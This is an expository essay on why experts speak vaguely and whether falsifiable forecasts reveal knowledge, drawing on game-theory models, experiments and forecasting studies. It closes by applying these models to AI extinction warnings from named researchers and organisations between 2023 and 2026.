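Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to choose an action. Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous a technology is, x, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The government chooses how strict its rules are, a, on the same scale, and its loss is (a − x)². The adviser wants rules that are stricter by 0.1, so the adviser's loss is (a − x − 0.1)² and the adviser's bias is 0.1. The adviser cannot prove any claim and cares only about the government's decision.

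If the government believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that the danger was 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and the numbers would stop being informative. Broad categories can remain informative, like Sally's rough statements about her ability, because the adviser could lie only by naming a different category, which would mislead the government more than the adviser wants.

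Suppose the adviser says "low" when the danger is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The government responds with the middle of each range, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. An adviser exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so the strictness that this adviser wants, c + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

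The government therefore chooses a strictness of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who knows that the danger is 0.25 wants a strictness of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they say "low". An adviser who knows that it is 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they say "high".

A third category will not fit on the scale. At every cutoff, the adviser is tempted to report the upper category, and resists only if that category is broad enough to make the government stricter than the adviser wants. Each category must therefore be 0.4 wider than the one below it. Three categories would need widths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. A bias of 0.05 would allow three categories and a bias of 0.01 would allow seven, while an adviser with a bias of 0.25 or more could convey nothing.

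The two words reduce the government's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The adviser's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the government could rely on exact, honest reports, so the adviser would gain on average by giving up the ability to exaggerate. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist and provided a correct proof.

### When listeners may misunderstand

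In Crawford and Sobel's model, the government knows exactly which values "high" covers. In practice, readers can misunderstand words, as Kent found with "a serious possibility". Blume and Board's *Intentional Vagueness* (2008) adds such misunderstandings to the model. In its simplest case, a danger is either absent (0) or present (1), and the government initially gives a probability of θ that it is present. The adviser sends a message m between 0 and 1, but the government hears a value drawn from a normal distribution around m, with standard deviation σ. The government then sets its strictness equal to its updated probability that the danger is present. The adviser wants the strictness to exceed the true value by b.

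An adviser who knows that the danger is present always sends 1, the clearest possible alarm. One who knows that it is absent could send 0, the clearest reassurance, but often sends something closer to the alarm. Blume and Board call this intentional vagueness, because the adviser adds to the confusion that the language already causes. When b is 0.5 and θ is above 0.5, this adviser's message is

m₀ = 1 − σ√(2 ln(θ/(1 − θ))),

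or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. If θ is 75% and σ is 0.5, the message is 0.26. The adviser wants a strictness of 0.5, and a government that learned nothing would choose 0.75, so the adviser wants to reassure it, but only partly. If θ were 60%, there would be less need for reassurance and the message would be 0.55.

Advisers with a small enough bias are as clear as the language allows. Above that level, they become vaguer as the bias grows, although Blume and Board prove this only for equilibria that satisfy a stability condition and find exceptions among other equilibria.

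An unreliable language can also improve communication. Suppose b is 0.6 and the language is perfectly clear. An adviser who knows there is no danger has to choose between a strictness of 0 and a strictness of 1. The adviser wants 0.6, which is closer to 1, so he or she raises a false alarm. The government therefore ignores all alarms. If the language is noisy and θ is 75%, the same adviser can send a message that leaves the government unsure and leads it to choose an intermediate strictness, so some information gets through. Noise helps in this way only when b is between 0.5 and θ. In other cases it can do harm. For example, if θ is 10% and b is 0.3, advisers can be fully honest in a clear language but convey nothing when σ is 1.

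### Vagueness between people who agree

People are also vague when they have no reason to mislead each other. Standard models imply that they would do at least as well with precise words, so Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, asks why they use vague ones. Lipman calls a word precise if it picks out a well-defined set. "Above six feet" is precise, although it doesn't give the exact height, whereas "tall" is vague because nobody can say where tallness begins. By this definition, the adviser's "high" is coarse but precise, since everyone knows it covers 0.3 to 1.

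In Lipman's example, a stranger has to pick out a traveller from three people at an airport. A friend knows the traveller's height but may use only one of two words to describe it. Under the best rule, the friend says "tall" for any height above the median and "short" for any other, and the stranger approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". The stranger finds the traveller 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. The friend cannot improve these odds by sometimes saying "tall" and sometimes "short" for the same height. If one word works better for that height, the friend should always use it, and if both work equally well, the friend loses nothing by always using the same one.

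This argument also applies to the obvious defences of vagueness. If the friend is unsure of the height, they could state their uncertainty precisely. If "tall" means something different for babies and basketball players, people could agree on a cutoff for each. Lipman thinks the models are missing something about how people think, not that vagueness is useless. For instance, a contract may require "appropriate care" because the people drafting it cannot imagine everything that might happen. More generally, Lipman suggests that people use vague words because they "have a vague view of the world", not to hide precise beliefs. If so, vague wording is weak evidence of any motive, because it is common even where nobody gains from it.

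### Vague messages in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can control what the speaker knows and wants. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) reports an experiment in which 96 participants played 21 rounds of a game. In each round, a leader and a follower each decided whether to contribute to a joint project. The project's value was low, intermediate or high, and only the leader knew which. The leader decided first, and the follower saw that decision. Both players did best if both contributed when the value was high and if neither did when it was low. At the intermediate value, both earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100. Leaders therefore had a reason to hide that the value was only intermediate.

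A third of the participants could send no messages. Another third had to name a single value, and when the true value was intermediate, 63% of their messages claimed it was high. The rest could also name several values or send a blank message. When the true value was intermediate, 28% of their messages claimed it was high, and 40% were vague or blank. In both groups, 28% of messages were exactly true, so vague and blank messages mostly replaced lies.

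Leaders said "high" 78% of the time when the value was high, so a vague message was a sign of a lower value and should not have hidden anything, but followers failed to notice. When a leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", the value was high in only 7% of cases, yet followers contributed 71% of the time. The 7% is a rough figure because few leaders used this wording. But followers in the group with vague messages also contributed 74% of the time after a contributing leader admitted that the value was intermediate, compared with 33% in the group without them. They seem to have paid less attention to whatever leaders said when leaders had more messages to choose from.

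In 2011, 42 students at Clemson University played a game closer to Crawford and Sobel's. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message to a receiver, who earned most by guessing the number correctly. The sender wanted a guess so much higher than the truth that, in theory, no message should have been credible. When senders had to name one number, 15% of their messages were true and 51% claimed the number was 5. When they could also name a range, such as "1, 2 or 3", 45% of their messages were ranges, and 57% of those ranges were true. Claims of 5 fell to 34%, and the average gap between message and truth fell from 1.52 to 1.22.

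Communication improved partly because senders with low numbers switched to ranges, so exact claims of high numbers became more reliable. About a quarter of the students also seemed willing to give up some money to avoid lying. But receivers took messages more literally. A statistical model of their reasoning suggests that this was mainly because they thought less carefully when the vocabulary was richer, which would make them easier to mislead.

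Later experiments support parts of this picture. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, found that senders who wrote in ordinary language still exaggerated, and still revealed more than theory predicts. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, tested a theory that ambiguous language reduces conflicts of interest, and found that such language had a significant effect on participants who were good at Bayesian reasoning. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything they knew, while the others sent vague messages. In a similar experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, senders used vagueness to exploit naive receivers, and receivers got more information when senders had to be precise.

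### How ambiguous theories spread

Vague claims can also become common without anyone planning it. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, model researchers who compete for credit. A precise theory earns a credit of 1 if it produces useful, repeatable results, which happens with probability p, and otherwise earns nothing. An ambiguous theory earns an average of q, which is less than 1 but more than 0 because its author can make it fit almost any result. If the two kinds of work cost c_L (low ambiguity) and c_H (high ambiguity), precision pays better when

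p − c_L > q − c_H.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.3. Precise work then earns 0.2 more credit on average. It is the better choice if it takes 0.1 more in time and money, but not if it takes 0.25 more. Researchers who cannot risk a failed project may prefer ambiguous work even when the difference in time and money is below 0.2. Ambiguous work can spread without anyone intending to mislead, because the researchers who happen to do it will get more of the jobs and grants.

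Frankenhuis and colleagues describe two ways to make an ambiguous theory fit the evidence. An author can stretch it to cover results outside its original scope, or narrow it afterwards so that it seems to have predicted exactly what happened. For example, a researcher might claim that people act more impulsively in neighbourhoods with "variable" resources. If the data support this for changes over time but not for differences between streets, the researcher can say that "variable" meant changes over time. A forecaster who warned of "instability" could also narrow the word's meaning after the event.

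The model's main weakness is that q is fixed. Other researchers who understood how easily an ambiguous theory can fit the data would give it less credit, just as a rational audience discounts an undated warning. Frankenhuis and colleagues therefore recommend closer scrutiny, which would lower q, and easier ways to produce precise theories. They also accept that ambiguity may be unavoidable when a field is new, as long as researchers admit it.

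### Information in analysts' words

If Lipman is right that people have a vague view of the world, their words may convey things they have not managed to put into numbers. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, looked for this in 209,723 reports by stock analysts on large US companies, published between 1995 and 2012. Each report contained text and a numerical earnings forecast. Xiao and Zang used a language model to classify every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and measured a report's tone as the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. If analysts had put everything they knew into their numbers, the tone should not have predicted the errors in those numbers.

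Companies tended to earn more than the analyst's forecast when the text of the report was optimistic, and less when it was pessimistic. The effect was small. When the tone was more optimistic by one standard deviation, the forecast error (forecast minus actual earnings) was lower by 6% of its standard deviation. But tone was two to three times as predictive in vaguer reports, which had more hedging words or more sentences without figures, as in other reports. Analysts also tended to revise their numerical forecasts later in the direction their words had indicated.

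These results show that vague words can be informative, but not why the analysts left the information out of their numbers. Xiao and Zang assume that analysts have no reason to mislead their institutional clients, and conclude that the missing knowledge was too vague to quantify. But the same pattern could appear if analysts protected their reputations by moving their numbers towards the public expectation, and put the rest of what they knew into words that nobody scores. The tone predicted errors better when analysts were busy, which suggests that some of them lacked the time to work out a number, and that some of the knowledge could have gone into the forecast with more effort.

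Xiao and Zang list artificial general intelligence, along with pandemics and climate change, as a threat about which experts can at most give warnings. Their data do not test this, because they concern company earnings, which are much easier to measure than such threats and are soon known. Still, the study gives a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because it has no number.

### Telling the motives apart

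One way to test whether experts are vague to protect their reputation or to persuade is to make outcomes easier to check. Crawford and Sobel's adviser cares only about the government's decision, and so would use the same two categories even if everyone learned the truth the next day. An expert who is vague to avoid being proved wrong has less reason to be vague if, for example, a panel will translate every forecast into a probability and score it. If vagueness falls when such a panel starts work, that would suggest reputation was a cause. If it doesn't fall, the cause could be persuasion or vague knowledge, but it could still be reputation, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts send coarse messages even when the audience always sees the outcome.

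Checking what people say, rather than how things turn out, can make them speak more vaguely. In *What happens in vagueness* (2025), participants played a game in which a schemer could recruit an accomplice to take money from a third player. When a "cop" was watching, schemers were more likely to send messages such as "Some things are better left unsaid", which usually still recruited the accomplice. Fact-checkers who punish false statements but ignore evasive ones might have the same effect on people who want to influence policy.

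A second test is whether the vagueness favours one policy. The adviser who wants stricter rules says "high" for the top 70% of the scale and "low" for only the bottom 30%, so "high" is less informative. With the opposite bias, the cutoff would be 0.7 and "low" would be less informative. Experts who care about their reputation instead lean towards whatever the public already expects. If the public estimate of a danger rose from 10% to 90%, the experts in the yes-or-no example would switch from always saying "no" to always saying "yes", whereas an adviser who wanted strict rules would still exaggerate the danger.

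A test of whether forecasters are vague in order to persuade has to compare how precise they are on each side of a question. Their conclusions alone are weak evidence of motive, because a person who sincerely thinks that AI is very dangerous will probably also campaign for strict rules. Giving exact figures for small risks but calling every larger one "serious" would be stronger evidence of a wish to persuade. But the larger risks may also be less well understood, so the comparison should use risks for which the evidence is about equally good.

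Anonymous surveys can also help to separate the motives. They remove most of the reason to protect a reputation, but respondents who expect the results to influence policy can still exaggerate.

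## Whether a falsifiable forecast proves knowledge

People often respond to a vague forecast by asking the forecaster what would prove it wrong. The demand comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement is one that evidence could refute. "All swans are white" is scientific in this sense because a single black swan would refute it, although no number of white ones could prove it. US courts apply a similar standard when deciding whether to admit expert testimony.

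Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, ask whether demanding falsifiable forecasts exposes experts who know nothing. They use Popper's strict sense, in which a forecast is falsifiable only if it rules something out completely. "There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2035" is not falsifiable in this sense, because it is compatible with either outcome. Popper knew that probabilities posed this problem. One remedy, dating to Cournot in 1843, is to treat very unlikely events as impossible.

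### Naming an impossible colour

Suppose a tester is about to draw a ball from an urn whose balls may be any of ten colours. A skilled expert has seen the urn's contents, while an unskilled one knows nothing about them. The tester pays an expert 1 for naming a colour that the expert says cannot be drawn, and charges a penalty of 8 if it is drawn.

An unskilled expert who simply says "red" could face an urn full of red balls and end up with a loss of 7. But if the expert picks the colour at random, the chance of being wrong is 10% whatever the urn contains, so the expected payoff is

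1 − 8 × 1/10 = 0.2.

Even an extreme pessimist would accept the offer on these terms. The expert knows nothing about the urn but knows the odds of the lottery they used to choose their claim, and the tester can't tell that they used one.

The tester could raise the penalty to 12, which would make a random claim worth −0.2. But an expert who knows that the urn contains equal numbers of all ten colours would also expect −0.2, and would refuse. With n colours, a reward of u and a penalty of d, a skilled expert will accept whatever the urn contains only if

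u ≥ d/n,

which is also the condition for random claims to break even. The higher penalty would still attract skilled experts who know that some colour makes up less than a twelfth of the balls. It would drive away those who know that no colour is rare, although their information is just as good.

Demanding a falsifiable forecast also makes honest experts misreport. If all ten colours are in the urn, a skilled expert still has to call one of them impossible. Requiring experts to rule out several colours does not help, because any reward large enough to attract every skilled expert would also attract guessers.

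### No penalty is large enough

A large enough penalty deters guessers in the urn example, but Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this is no longer true when data keep arriving. In their general model, an expert announces a theory that gives the probability of each next outcome after any possible history. The theory is falsifiable if, whatever has happened so far, it rules out some finite run of future outcomes. The tester pays a small reward for the theory and imposes a penalty if a run it ruled out occurs.

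A coin tossed every day shows how an unskilled expert can cope. There are 1,024 possible sequences for the first ten tosses, and the expert picks one at random and calls it impossible. The expert then does the same for one of the 2,048 possible sequences for the next 11 tosses, one of the 4,096 for the 12 after that, and so on. However the coin falls, the chance that the theory is ever refuted is at most

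1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512.

With a reward of 1, the expert can therefore accept any penalty below 512. If the penalty is larger, the expert starts with longer sequences. The theory rules out something at every stage, as Popper's criterion requires, but only something so specific that it will almost certainly not happen. Someone could make an undated warning of an AI catastrophe falsifiable just as easily by adding that the catastrophe will not happen on one randomly chosen day.

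Most of the theorem's assumptions work against the unskilled expert. The expert has to fix the whole theory before seeing any data, the tester never stops checking, the penalty can be as large as the tester likes, and the expert judges every plan by the worst data that could follow. Since guessing is worthwhile even under these conditions, it would also be worthwhile for a more optimistic expert. The assumption that the tester has no prior helps the expert, because the tester then cannot dismiss any theory as implausible. The theorem also assumes that the expert regards a private lottery as real protection, and an expert who worried about the worst outcome of the lottery itself would not.

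Paying experts when the data support their theory works no better. Suppose the tester pays 1 if the data fall within a range that the expert's theory, if true, would produce 95% of the time. A skilled expert will collect the payment 95% of the time. An unskilled expert can collect it almost as often, whatever the data turn out to be, by using a suitable random method to choose a theory. The unskilled expert therefore would not pay even a small cost to learn the truth.

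The proof treats forecasting as a game between the expert and nature. If the expert knew how nature was choosing the data, they could do well by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that a single random mixture of theories does about as well whatever nature does. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which can fail when the contract consists of penalties.

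### A penalty that does deter guessers

Olszewski and Sandroni use that gap to build a contract that screens experts. The tester observes one swan after another and pays the expert 0.05 for any theory about their colours. For each theory, the tester chooses a number m so that, if the theory is true, the first non-white swan has at most a 1% chance of appearing after m or more white ones. The expert pays a penalty of 1 if it does appear then.

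A skilled expert who reports the truth expects at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and so accepts. An unskilled expert can choose a theory at random, but for any way of choosing, some number of swans exceeds m for at least 95% of the theories. If the first non-white swan appears after that many white ones, the unskilled expert expects to lose at least 0.90, so a pessimist who considers this possibility will refuse.

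This contract deters unskilled experts only if they think one particular pattern of data has at least a 5% chance of occurring, although Olszewski and Sandroni cite a more complicated contract that catches guessers under many more patterns. The contract also has no deadline, so a non-white swan can count against the expert however late it appears. It would not work with a deadline, because earlier work by the same economists shows that an unskilled expert can pass any test that must reach a verdict by a date known in advance and that any expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass.

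In *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni also show that a test guessers cannot pass has to use the expert's predictions for circumstances that have not yet arisen, not just for what happens next. This result is a better reason to ask forecasters what would change their minds than the idea that any refutable claim is a sign of knowledge.

### Testers who already know something

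The impossibility results hold when the expert may announce any theory. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, instead considers testers who accept only theories of a certain kind. Suppose everyone agrees that a coin has a fixed bias, and a forecaster claims to know it. The tester can compare the forecaster with an imaginary outsider who starts by treating every bias as equally likely and learns from each toss. The forecaster passes if their forecast gave the actual sequence of tosses a higher probability than the outsider's forecasts did.

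If a coin lands heads in 70 of 100 tosses, a forecaster who had said the chance of heads was 70% passes, having given the sequence almost nine times the outsider's probability. One who had said 50% fails, having given it less than a four-hundredth of the outsider's probability. Someone who guessed the chance of heads at random would have had about a 19% chance of passing. With 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, that chance would be under 3%.

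The test depends on the agreement that the bias is fixed. Without it, a guesser could copy the outsider's forecasts but rule out one sequence of ten tosses, chosen at random, and spread its probability over the others. After ten tosses, this forecast beats the outsider's unless the excluded sequence has occurred, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Pomatto proves that a tester can separate skilled from unskilled forecasters only if some outsider, uncertain which of the permitted theories is true, would make forecasts that differ substantially from all of those theories. The outsider in the coin example meets this condition because they are still learning the bias and so change their forecast after each toss, while each permitted theory keeps the same forecast throughout.

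A tester with a prior can judge an expert by comparing the expert's forecasts with the tester's own. Stewart (2009) proposes such a test in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*. Experts pass if they eventually predict the data better than the tester and their forecasts do not become too similar to the tester's too quickly. The tester assigns zero probability to an unskilled expert passing. A skilled expert fails only if the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities without help.

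Rules about how experts must respond to evidence can also help expose unskilled ones. *Claim Validation* (2014), which considers general claims such as the one about swans, finds that unskilled experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to stay sceptical whatever the evidence, but a tester can catch them if they have to accept well-supported claims. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a tester can identify the better informed of two experts by comparing them, even though testing one expert alone is impossible in general.

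The audiences in reputational models have priors, so the strongest impossibility result does not apply to them. But these tests need a long series of outcomes, so a tester with only one outcome can't use them to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### Experts who can find out more

In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) offer a different defense of Popper's criterion. They argue that it can identify worthless theories if skilled experts can acquire additional information.

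Suppose the penalty in the urn example is 12. An unskilled expert, who knows only that the ten colours are equally common and cannot find out more, expects −0.2 from a random claim and refuses the contract. A skilled expert can pay 0.5 to find out which ball will come up, then safely name any other colour and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The tester can therefore set a penalty high enough to deter guessers but still attract experts who can investigate.

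The higher penalty would not deter every unskilled expert, though. A charlatan who is certain that the urn contains no red balls will name red however large the penalty is. Falsifiability is therefore much less effective at deterring people who are confident and wrong than people who know they are guessing.

### Watching a forecast change

An audience might hope to learn more by following a forecaster's predictions over time. Skilled forecasters receive better signals, which agree more often, so their views should be steadier. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models a politician who watches an election forecaster during one campaign and then decides whether to hire them for the next. If the politician could see the forecaster's private signals, both accuracy and consistency would be useful evidence. It would sometimes even make sense to hire a forecaster who was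 consistently wrong, because an election result can be a poor guide to what voters had wanted.

But a forecaster who knows that consistency counts can repeat their first prediction. Deb and colleagues prove that, if the hiring rule involves no randomness, the politician can do no better than to judge the forecaster on one prediction, made at a well-chosen time, and ignore the rest. Under that rule, forecasters have no reason to misreport which outcome they think is more likely.

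The best time is often well before the election, because unskilled forecasters catch up as more information comes in. The table is based on the assumptions that both candidates start with an even chance, that the result reveals what voters wanted, and that each signal is right 80% of the time for a skilled forecaster and 60% for an unskilled one.

| Signals received before the prediction | Skilled forecasters who are right | Unskilled forecasters who are right | Gap in percentage points |
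|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 |

The best time to ask is at the fifth signal, but even then a correct prediction raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled from only 50% to 58%.

The politician can do slightly better by hiring at random in some cases. With three signals, the best rule lets forecasters choose between predicting after the second signal and waiting for the third. A correct early prediction guarantees the job, and a correct late one gives an 83% chance of it. Forecasters predict early if their first two signals agree, which happens more often for skilled forecasters. The gap between skilled and other forecasters' chances of being hired rises from 24.8 to 25.3 percentage points. The audience rewards people for being right early, as in Smirnov and Starkov's model, but here it does so by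 design.

These results hold only when there are two possible outcomes, and the test can fail if one is much more likely than the other. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with a 10% prior, even a skilled expert who receives a "yes" signal puts the risk at 31%. If experts were asked after one signal which outcome is more likely, they would all say no catastrophe, so their answers would not show which experts are skilled.

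### Forecasts with extra decimal places

Audiences may also take an exact-looking number as a sign of careful work. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Overprecise forecasts*, tested this on 389,467 forecasts of US companies' annual earnings per share, made by 12,508 analysts between 1986 and 2015. They called a forecast overprecise if it had more decimal places than the most common number among analysts covering the same company that year. For example, 17 of the 20 analysts who followed Monsanto in 2015 used two decimal places, so the forecasts from the other three, who used three decimal places, were overprecise. About 5% of all forecasts were overprecise.

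These forecasts were less accurate than those of other analysts. On a scale from 0 for the least accurate forecast for a company that year to 1 for the most accurate, they scored 0.018 lower, after accounting for differences such as experience and how early the analyst made the forecast. The difference is small compared with the average score of 0.64, but it went in the same direction in 27 of the 30 years. It remained when Dong and colleagues cut off the extra digits, so the digits themselves did not cause it.

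Analysts gave extra digits in 6.8% of forecasts after two years in the job, but in only 1.2% after 23 years. Dong and colleagues think that inexperienced analysts trust their financial models too much and copy whatever number the model produces. Extra digits were also more common in bolder forecasts and at large brokerages, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. Share prices reacted less to overprecise forecasts, but the difference was smaller than their lower accuracy warranted, so investors seem to have only partly noticed that these forecasts were less accurate.

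The study measures how an analyst's number compares with other analysts' numbers, not how sure the analyst was. It doesn't show that fewer digits are better, since earlier research found that rounded forecasts are also less accurate than others. The study is also compatible with Friedman and colleagues' finding that rounding good forecasters' probabilities loses information. Skilled forecasters may need exact numbers to convey what they know, but forecasters without that knowledge can give exact numbers too.

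### Easy and hard tests

Every earnings forecast in that study could be checked, but how much an audience learns when a forecast passes the check depends on how likely a guesser's forecast would have been to pass too.

Suppose that half of all experts have seen which ball will come out of the ten-colour urn, and the rest are guessing. If the audience asks for a colour that will not come up, informed experts are always right and guessers are right 90% of the time. A correct answer raises an expert's reputation from 0.50 only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. If the audience asks for the colour that will come up, guessers are right only 10% of the time, and a correct answer raises an expert's reputation to 0.91. Both claims are falsifiable, and being wrong about either exposes the expert as a guesser. But an expert would have to answer the first question correctly 22 times in a row to earn the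 same reputation as answering the second correctly once.

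## Whether open-ended AI catastrophe warnings fit the models

An open-ended warning of AI catastrophe never faces a test, easy or hard, because it sets no date on which anyone could check it. Tetlock's explanation for vague pundits, that they are protecting their reputations, applies to such a warning only if four premises hold:

1. The speaker values a reputation for accuracy.
2. The speaker knows more about the timing or probability than they say.
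3. The speaker expects vagueness to protect that reputation.
4. The audience does not fully discount vague warnings.

If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 41%. The explanation doesn't always need the fourth premise, though. Even if the audience is fully rational, an expert who fears a sharp fall in reputation gains by leaving out the date, because their reputation then declines slowly.

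### What each speaker commits to

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, put their forecast in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "It" is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

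Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added a figure. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both statements. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes a warning that Christiano gave the same week.

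| Warning | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | None | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | None | "Everyone dies" | "If anyone builds it" |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "by the end of the decade" | "could" | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | "within the next decade" | ">10%" | None |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "in the very near term" | "meaningful risk" | None |
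| Christiano's lecture, November 2026 | "within the next 3 years" | "high risk", then "something like a coin flip" | For the coin flip, development as fast as possible |
| Christiano's interview, November 2026 | "over the next year" | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None |

Only the 2023 statement and the book give no indication of timing. The statement is a recommendation, so no event could prove it wrong, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

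Coxon's sentence is about what AI developers believe, so an anonymous survey of lab staff could test it now, without waiting for the end of the decade. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he also gave the *Wall Street Journal* an earlier date, saying that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027.

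Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, but his own figure of ">10%" covers the period to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. The figure is also a minimum, so it fits a private estimate of 11% or 90%.

Christiano's November figures can be compared with each other but not directly with Hubinger's, because they refer to a takeover, which people might survive. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant. In the interview, Christiano put the one-year risk without precautions at "significantly more than" 10%, and in the lecture he said that much of the three-year risk lay in the later years. The figures are therefore compatible, which is weak evidence that they come from a single underlying estimate.

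### Reputation as a reason for silence

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction risk was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. His testimony supports the first premise, but he describes pressure to say nothing. The yes-or-no example gives the same result, since every expert says "no" at a 10% prior. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky similarly blamed people's failure to act on signs of danger on their reluctance to look foolish.

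If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the incentive to stay silent becomes stronger. Nobody would survive to credit a correct warning or to blame a mistaken reassurance. An expert with a "yes" signal, facing an audience that expects honesty, can then expect:

Say "yes": 0.21 × 0 + 0.79 × 0.33 ≈ 0.26

Say "no": 0.21 × 0 + 0.79 × 0.57 ≈ 0.45

The advantage of saying "no" grows from 0.14 to 0.19, and it no longer depends on the prior being low. The expert's reputation matters only if people survive, and in that case "no" was the right answer. So the expert would say "no" even if everyone thought extinction was 90% likely. This calculation ignores rewards the expert receives before the outcome, such as publicity, and it does not apply to a takeover that leaves an audience alive.

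When the prior probability of catastrophe is low, the models therefore predict silence rather than vague alarm. A reputational explanation of an alarm needs a further assumption, such as an audience with a higher prior. Coxon described labs where people commonly talk of "crunch time" and "endgame", and Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Warning of catastrophe may be the conventional choice for someone who mainly wants the respect of such colleagues.

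In another version of the example, the experts know how skilled they are. Some of them do give warnings, but a rational listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 10% to about 22%. A critic who uses this model to explain AI catastrophe warnings therefore has to accept that the warnings contain information.

Some warnings also cost the person who gives them money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Someone who wanted only a reputation for accuracy could have waited and then given the same warning. Giving up the shares also counters the charge that he was talking up Anthropic's value, although he still has shares in OpenAI. He may still have wanted esteem, since giving up money made him more credible and the post brought him a huge audience. His losing money also doesn't show that he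 is right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his concern was about what the pressure would lead to.

Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, and Christiano gave his warnings while joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, so the argument that people sacrifice something by giving such warnings is weaker in their case.

### What the speakers hold back

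The second premise requires a gap between what people say and what they know. Coxon claims to have seen one, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements lean towards what the public already believes, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model with a naive audience predicts. But this would be evidence about people who sound calm in public, rather than those who issue warnings. Coxon is also a single witness and gave no private figures to compare with the public ones. Employees may have other reasons to soften their language, such as instructions from a press office.

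Christiano's behaviour points the other way. He told his Toronto audience that the risk was high and that it was hard to say what "high" meant, but then he gave a figure. When Patel asked for a number, he gave another, and added that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. Between September and November he went from "the very near term" to deadlines of one and three years. Someone trying to keep his forecasts from being checked would have little reason to make them more precise. He also wasn't just repeating a majority view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view that labs should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

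An expert who gives a probability does not always know more than one who warns only in words. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years, while warning that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". If other experts are also relying on gut feelings, those who give no number may have no more precise estimate to withhold.

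Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know when superintelligence will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call the timing a "hard call" and write that superintelligence might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They point to others' poor record of forecasting AI. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Expert forecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

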